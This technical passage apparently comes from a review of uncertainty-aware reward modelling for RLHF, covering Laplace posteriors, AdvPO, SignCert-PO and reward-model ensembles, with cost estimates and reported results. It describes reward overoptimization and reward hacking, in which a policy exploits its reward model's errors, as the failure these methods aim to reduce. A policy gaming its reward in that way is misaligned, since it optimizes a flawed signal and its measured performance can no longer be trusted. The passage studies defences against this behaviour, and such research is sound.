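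This is encouraging for any variance computed from last-layer features, including a Laplace variance. But the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow over a training run, so they would be correlated even if $U$ could not distinguish good responses from bad ones at the same step.

They then trained policies with a penalty based on each response's own $U$, in the same position as a Laplace penalty. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the results:

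| Comparison | Dialogue: win / tie / loss (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against plain PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Per-response penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
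| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

The first row is the best available evidence for a Laplace penalty in reinforcement learning, but it is modest. The percentages appear to come from about 200 comparisons on dialogue and 100 on TL;DR. If so, the dialogue result is 67 wins and 54 losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The TL;DR result is more convincing, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also examined Bayesian uncertainty on the last-layer features as an error signal, but did not include a policy trained with it in this comparison.

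### One adversary for the whole policy

AdvPO, the main method in the paper, replaces the separate penalties with a single adversary. The adversary picks one set of head weights within the confidence region, and those weights have to score every response. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of a set of acceptable reference responses. The policy's worst-case gain over the references is

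$$\hat{w}^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

The same algebra works with $H$ in place of $M$. The expression is then a lower quantile of the posterior for the policy's average improvement over the references. If the references answer the same prompts, features that depend only on the prompt cancel in $g$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this objective is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose every policy response has two more units of humour than the references, and use $H$ from the running example. Each response's reward relative to the references has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4/1.5} \approx 1.63$. The average has the same standard deviation, so both rules subtract the same amount. If instead half the responses have two more units and half have two fewer, each still has a standard deviation of 1.63, but the average shift in humour is zero. AdvPO then subtracts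 nothing, because no single humour weight could make both halves worse than predicted.

That is reasonable for a developer who cares only about the average reward. It gives less protection against individual bad responses, and that protection is often the reason for penalizing uncertainty.

AdvPO beat plain PPO by 75% to 18% on TL;DR, but much of that lead may come from the reference responses, because it shrank to 55% against 39% when PPO used the same references. With fixed head weights, subtracting the references' reward cannot change which policy is best and can only make training less noisy. The gain from pessimism is therefore probably closer to the smaller lead. AdvPO also applies its adversary to the policy as a whole, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a penalty of $k\sqrt\Lambda$ on each response.

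### Advantages that might have the wrong sign

A policy update raises the probability of a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Ono and colleagues build their method, SignCert-PO, on how easily that sign could flip. They let the head weights move by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts a response's advantage most, which gives

$$\tilde{A}_j = A_j - \operatorname{sign}(A_j)\,\epsilon\,\lVert z_j-\bar{z}\rVert.$$

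An appendix derives the Laplace counterpart, in which an ellipsoid shaped by $H$ replaces the ball of radius $\epsilon$, and $s_j$, the posterior standard deviation of the advantage, replaces $\lVert z_j - \bar{z}\rVert$. The appendix also shows that averaging the advantage over the posterior gives the ordinary Dr.GRPO update. A Laplace posterior on the head can therefore affect training only if the developer uses more than its mean.

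A variance penalty lowers the reward of every uncertain response, but SignCert-PO's correction lowers positive advantages and raises negative ones. In a group of A and B, B's advantage is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.82. With $\epsilon = 1$ in the Laplace version, B's advantage becomes −0.72, so the update discourages the uncertain response, as a penalty would. If B had trailed A by the same margin, its advantage would have gone from −0.10 to 0.72, and the update would have encouraged an uncertain and apparently worse response.

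These reversals are deliberate. The developer sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch change sign, and one set of experiments used 40%. A gentler option, given here for illustration, would be to multiply each advantage by $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the posterior probability that its sign is wrong. For A and B, $q$ is 45%, so the update would keep its direction but shrink to about a tenth of its size.

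The main experiments use the plain ball, not the Laplace ellipsoid. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. P stands for Pythia and Q for Qwen2.5, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

| Method | TL;DR, P 1 | TL;DR, Q 1.5 | TL;DR, P 2.8 | TL;DR, Q 3 | AlpacaFarm, Q 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Q 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
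| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO, no correction | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. The exception was TL;DR with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where a method that modifies reward-model training did best, at 78.3%. Some of the differences are small, and several results for the ensemble and AdvPO come from a single seed. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

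In the ensemble's row, the penalty did worse than no correction in all four TL;DR settings. This is a reason for caution about Laplace penalties, which have the same form, $r - k\Lambda$, but a different source of variance. The ensemble's three models were each smaller than the single proxy, to keep the total size similar, so weaker rewards may explain part of the loss. A Laplace penalty would keep the full-sized model. However, larger ensemble members did not help in the one setting where Ono and colleagues tried them, TL;DR with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

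They overstate the problem when they criticize a single adversary like AdvPO's for penalizing reliable and unreliable responses alike. Expanding the gradient in their own lemma shows that each response's correction is proportional to how far its features lie along one shared direction. The corrections therefore differ between responses, but they don't account for uncertainty in any other direction.

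Other results from this work are relevant to whether a fixed posterior remains useful as the policy changes. Throughout training, the distance at which an advantage's sign flips, $|A_j|/\lVert z_j - \bar{z}\rVert$, predicted robustness to changes in all the reward model's weights. Advantages with larger flip distances also more often had the same sign under the gold model. But flip distance increases with the size of the advantage, which alone might explain this agreement. Comparing responses with advantages of similar size would show whether the features add any predictive information.

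SignCert-PO also did better than stopping Dr.GRPO early would have. On TL;DR with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined, and even its peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest when the proxy was trained on 116,000 comparisons and narrowed with more data, as one would expect of a correction for epistemic uncertainty.

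SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, it won 60.0% of comparisons against 21.0% for Dr.GRPO, and it was also ahead at 0.005. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. A developer who adds a Laplace penalty should therefore keep the KL term, at least until published runs show that the penalty works without it.

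## What it costs compared with an ensemble

An ensemble provides a variance without a curvature matrix or a prior, but it needs several models, while a Laplace posterior needs only one. The difference in compute depends on the stage, because some methods take little compute to fit but a lot to use on each response.

The table gives estimates, not measurements, of what each option requires beyond the resources for one ordinary reward model. They assume a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, 4,096 features entering the head, and rank-8 adapters on 64 matrices. The ensembles have five members, and $E$ is the number of training passes through the comparisons.

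| Option | Extra fitting, per training response | Extra storage | Extra scoring, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | $4E$ forward and $4E$ backward passes | 56 GB | 4 forward passes |
| LoRA ensemble | $4E$ forward and $4E$ backward passes | 34 MB | 4 forward passes |
| Ensemble of linear heads | 1 forward pass | under 0.1 MB | 4 dot products |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 forward pass | 67 MB | 1 quadratic form |
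| Laplace-LoRA | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | about 24 MB | 1 backward pass |

A LoRA ensemble takes less storage than a full ensemble because its members share the frozen weights. It still needs as many forward passes, because each member's adapter changes the activations from the first adapted layer upwards.

Last-layer Laplace adds almost no computation or memory to scoring. Its covariance matrix has $4096^2 \approx 16.8$ million entries, which take up 67 MB in total at 32 bits each. Computing $z^\top H^{-1}z$ takes about 17 million multiplications, while a forward pass takes about 7 billion per token.

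Laplace-LoRA needs a backward pass for each variance. This pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, or about twice as much if the software recomputes activations to save memory. The low-rank products add fewer than 50 million multiplications. In total, Laplace-LoRA takes as much computation as two to three forward passes, which is about half of what five LoRA models need but little or no less than three need.

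The backward pass also needs more memory, because the software has to keep activations that ordinary scoring can discard. It must store each response's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training sums them. At 32-bit precision, each gradient takes 17 MB, so a batch of 32 responses needs about 540 MB. Subtracting the average gradient of 12,500 candidates would require either storing all their gradients, which takes 210 GB, or running a second round of backward passes.

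Best-of-$n$ sampling can avoid most of this work by computing variances in descending order of plain reward and stopping early. In the earlier example with one strange response in 100, the search stopped after roughly 20 responses. Laplace-LoRA would then need 12,500 forward passes and about 20 backward passes. A five-member ensemble would need 62,500 forward passes, because even its average reward depends on every member.

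In reinforcement learning, every response needs a variance, but scoring is a small part of the computation. Suppose the policy and the reward model are the same size, PPO trains four times on each batch of responses, and each training pass takes as much compute as three forward passes. Updating the policy then takes the equivalent of 12 forward passes per response. Generation, the reference model and the reward model add about one each, for a total of 15, ignoring the value network. Laplace-LoRA raises the total to 16 or 17, and a five-member ensemble to 19.

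Memory can be a harder limit. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run PPO with three complete 7-billion-parameter reward models because they would have had to load all three at once.

### Measured fitting costs

Yang and colleagues timed LoRA fine-tuning of Llama2-7B with and without the Laplace fit. Each run had 10,000 steps with four questions per step, and they accumulated the curvature every 1,000 steps.

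| Dataset | Training questions | LoRA alone (seconds) | With Laplace (seconds) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 8,287 | 8,442 | 1.9% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 8,684 | 8,839 | 1.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 10,500 | 11,141 | 6.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 10,301 | 10,942 | 6.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 9,268 | 10,526 | 13.6% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 16,964 | 17,636 | 4.0% |

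Memory use rose by about 1 to 5%, for example from 8.34 to 8.43 GB on Winogrande-small. A finished model needs only one curvature fit, so Yang and colleagues expect the extra time to be around 1% in practice.

That figure is probably too low for a reward model that trains on each comparison once, because a full curvature pass would then take about as long as the training itself. It needs one forward and one backward pass per response, the same as one epoch of LoRA training. One backward pass per comparison is enough because the gradients for the two possible labels are multiples of the same vector. The Winogrande-small run went through its 640 questions more than 60 times, so one more pass would add less than 2%.

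The timings also suggest that the curvature sum did not use ten full passes over the data. Winogrande-medium has four times as many questions as Winogrande-small, but the extra time was 155 seconds for both. At training speed, ten passes over the medium dataset would have taken about 5,600 seconds. Unless the passes ran far faster than training, the sum probably covered only part of the data.

A developer can save time by computing the curvature on a random sample of comparisons and scaling it up, but the estimate will be poor for rare features. In the running example, 2 of the 42 comparisons involve humour, and a random sample of four misses both 82% of the time. The humour weight then keeps its prior variance of 1 instead of falling to 0.67. If the sample includes one of the two, scaling up reduces the variance to 0.28, which is too small.

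These measurements cover fitting, not scoring thousands of responses. Training on Winogrande-small took about 0.2 seconds per question. If computing a reward and its gradient took as long per response, computing variances would take about 43 minutes for all 12,500 responses to one prompt and about 4 seconds for the top 20.

### What the additional models buy

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tested them in much the same design that Yang and colleagues later used for Laplace-LoRA. They tried three ways of combining the five rewards: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average.

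With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the gold reward at $n = 12{,}500$ by about 30% over a single model. When the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, the gain was about 75%, and only plain averaging still overoptimized. These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold reward and on how far the single model's result had already fallen. They don't show how much an ensemble would help a developer who stopped at a smaller $n$.

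In PPO without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest reward or subtracting the variance across its members reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. Four ensemble members usually did about as well as five, and noticeably better than three.

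The ensemble needed little compute in this experiment because the five small reward models together had less than a sixth of the policy's parameters. Generating 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 GPU-hours, or 0.2 GPU-seconds per response. An ensemble needs relatively more compute when each reward model is as large as the policy.

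Averaging an ensemble's rewards also cancels some of the members' errors if those errors differ. A Laplace posterior lacks this benefit because its mean is the original model's reward, with all its errors.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits its reward model's errors, but did not eliminate it. Some forms persisted because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. But they require a separate pretraining run for each member, which takes far more compute than any option in the table.

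A simple model illustrates how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each of $K$ members has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big), \qquad \text{expected variance between members} = (1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

For the strange responses in the earlier example, $\sigma$ was 3. If five members have independent errors, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1.34, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 3. At $\rho = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the average's error rises to 2.88, close to that of a single model, but the standard deviation of the members' scores falls to about 0.95. Higher correlation therefore makes the ensemble look more confident even though averaging reduces the error less.

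A Laplace posterior can detect some errors that ensemble members share. Fully fine-tuned models that start from the same pretrained weights keep the same value for any weight that no training comparison changed, so they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. A Laplace posterior that covers such a weight gives it the full prior variance, which adds uncertainty to the rewards that depend on it.

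### Different optima

A Laplace posterior describes the neighbourhood of one optimum, while the separate training runs of an ensemble may settle in several.

Suppose two solutions fit the comparisons equally well, but one scores an unusual response at 2 and the other at −2, each with a posterior variance of 0.25. A Laplace posterior around the first solution gives a reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which practically rules out the second solution's score. Treating both solutions as equally likely gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.25. If each training run is equally likely to reach either solution, five runs will include both 94% of the time, and three runs will include both 75% of the time.

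It is less clear how often fine-tuned reward models reach separate optima. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work in which averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions improved reliability on unfamiliar inputs. If the models were in separate optima, their averaged weights might fit the comparisons badly. The improvement therefore suggests that fine-tuned models often lie in one connected region of low loss, although a single Gaussian may still fit that region poorly. Weight averaging requires several training runs but only one forward pass per response, and it does not provide a variance by itself.

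### Cheaper ensembles

Regularized linear heads trained on the same fixed features end up identical unless training penalizes each head's distance from its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* uses this penalty for its small network heads.

As an illustration, apply that penalty to linear heads in the running example. Near the optimum, a head that starts at $w_0$ ends at

$$w = \frac{f\hat{w}+\lambda w_0}{f+\lambda},$$

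where $f$ is the curvature from the comparisons and $\hat{w}$ is the weight they favour by themselves. If the starting weights come from the prior, the variance between heads is $\lambda/(f+\lambda)^2$, while the Laplace variance is $1/(f+\lambda)$. The two agree where there are no data, but the heads are too confident elsewhere. Even infinitely many heads would give variances of 0.05 for response A and 1.84 for response B, compared with 0.45 and 3.21 from the Laplace posterior. Nonlinear heads can reach different optima, so this argument does not apply to them.

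Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared three ways to build an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models. The first used three complete models. The second put three linear heads on shared layers and trained the heads and layers together. The third gave each member its own head and LoRA adapter. Adapters worked poorly on a model that had not been trained to predict rewards, so the team first fully fine-tuned the shared layers on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on another. This method therefore needs compute for the shared fine-tuning as well as for the adapters.

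They judged the responses by how often GPT-4 preferred them to a baseline's. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the complete models and the LoRA ensemble did best, ahead of the linear heads. The LoRA ensemble also did best in PPO, where it was compared only with the linear heads and a single model. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, policies trained with the LoRA ensemble scored $4.35 \pm 0.12$ and those trained with linear heads $4.20 \pm 0.10$, a difference that could easily be noise.

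Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward did about as well as using the average alone, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from averaging. However, $n$ was at most 200, or about 4.3 nats of KL divergence, which may have been too little optimization for a penalty to matter.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with linear heads. In PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, three heads on a shared model reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete models. The shared model needed one epoch of training and each complete model had three, so the full ensemble needed about nine times as much training. The evidence on linear heads is therefore mixed, but the PPO result makes them hard to rule out as a way to save compute.

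LoRA ensembles can have the opposite problem of saving storage without providing enough disagreement. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles measured uncertainty poorly, and suspected that their members were too similar. Their remedy stacks the members' $A$ matrices and rewards diversity through

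$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. For five rank-1 adapters with rows of equal length, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ if they are perpendicular.

Ensemble members with different weights may not disagree about rewards in a useful way. The published loss also applies the Bradley-Terry model to the members' average reward, so each member does not have to fit the comparisons on its own. For example, two members that predict reward differences of 3 and −1 have the same loss as two that both predict 1. A developer should therefore check that the members agree on familiar responses.

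Zhai and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward during reinforcement learning, alongside a KL penalty. They tested summarization with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 350-million-parameter reward model, and dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model. They report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization. For dialogue, they chose a 3-billion-parameter gold model because it had more training data, although it was smaller than the reward model it was used to evaluate.

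### Comparisons at equal cost

*RewardUQ* compares last-layer Laplace with twenty network heads. The two need nearly the same compute for scoring because both use one forward pass, and neither was consistently better.

The original Laplace-LoRA experiments compared one Laplace model with three LoRA models on multiple-choice questions. When a question has two options, scoring takes similar compute with either method, because Laplace-LoRA needs a backward pass for each option. The Laplace model was usually better calibrated and needed only one training run, but the experiments tested predicted probabilities, not reward penalties.

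Two reinforcement learning experiments compared one larger reward model with three smaller ones of roughly the same total size. These were the AdvPO test of how well uncertainty follows reward errors and Ono and colleagues' summarization runs. The larger model did better in both, though neither experiment trained a policy with a Laplace penalty.

The most direct comparison, between one Laplace-LoRA reward model and a plain ensemble with the same budget, is missing for both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues obtained their best-of-$n$ gain over an ensemble by adding a Laplace posterior to each of its members. With five members, computing the reward and variance of a response this way takes five forward and five backward passes, more than any option in the table.

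A fair best-of-$n$ test would compare one Laplace-LoRA model, a three-member LoRA ensemble and a larger single model on the same pool of responses, with about the same scoring time. It would tune each penalty coefficient on separate prompts and report gold reward along with the measured compute for fitting and scoring. Including the larger model would show whether extra computation helps more when it is used to make rewards more accurate or to estimate their variance.
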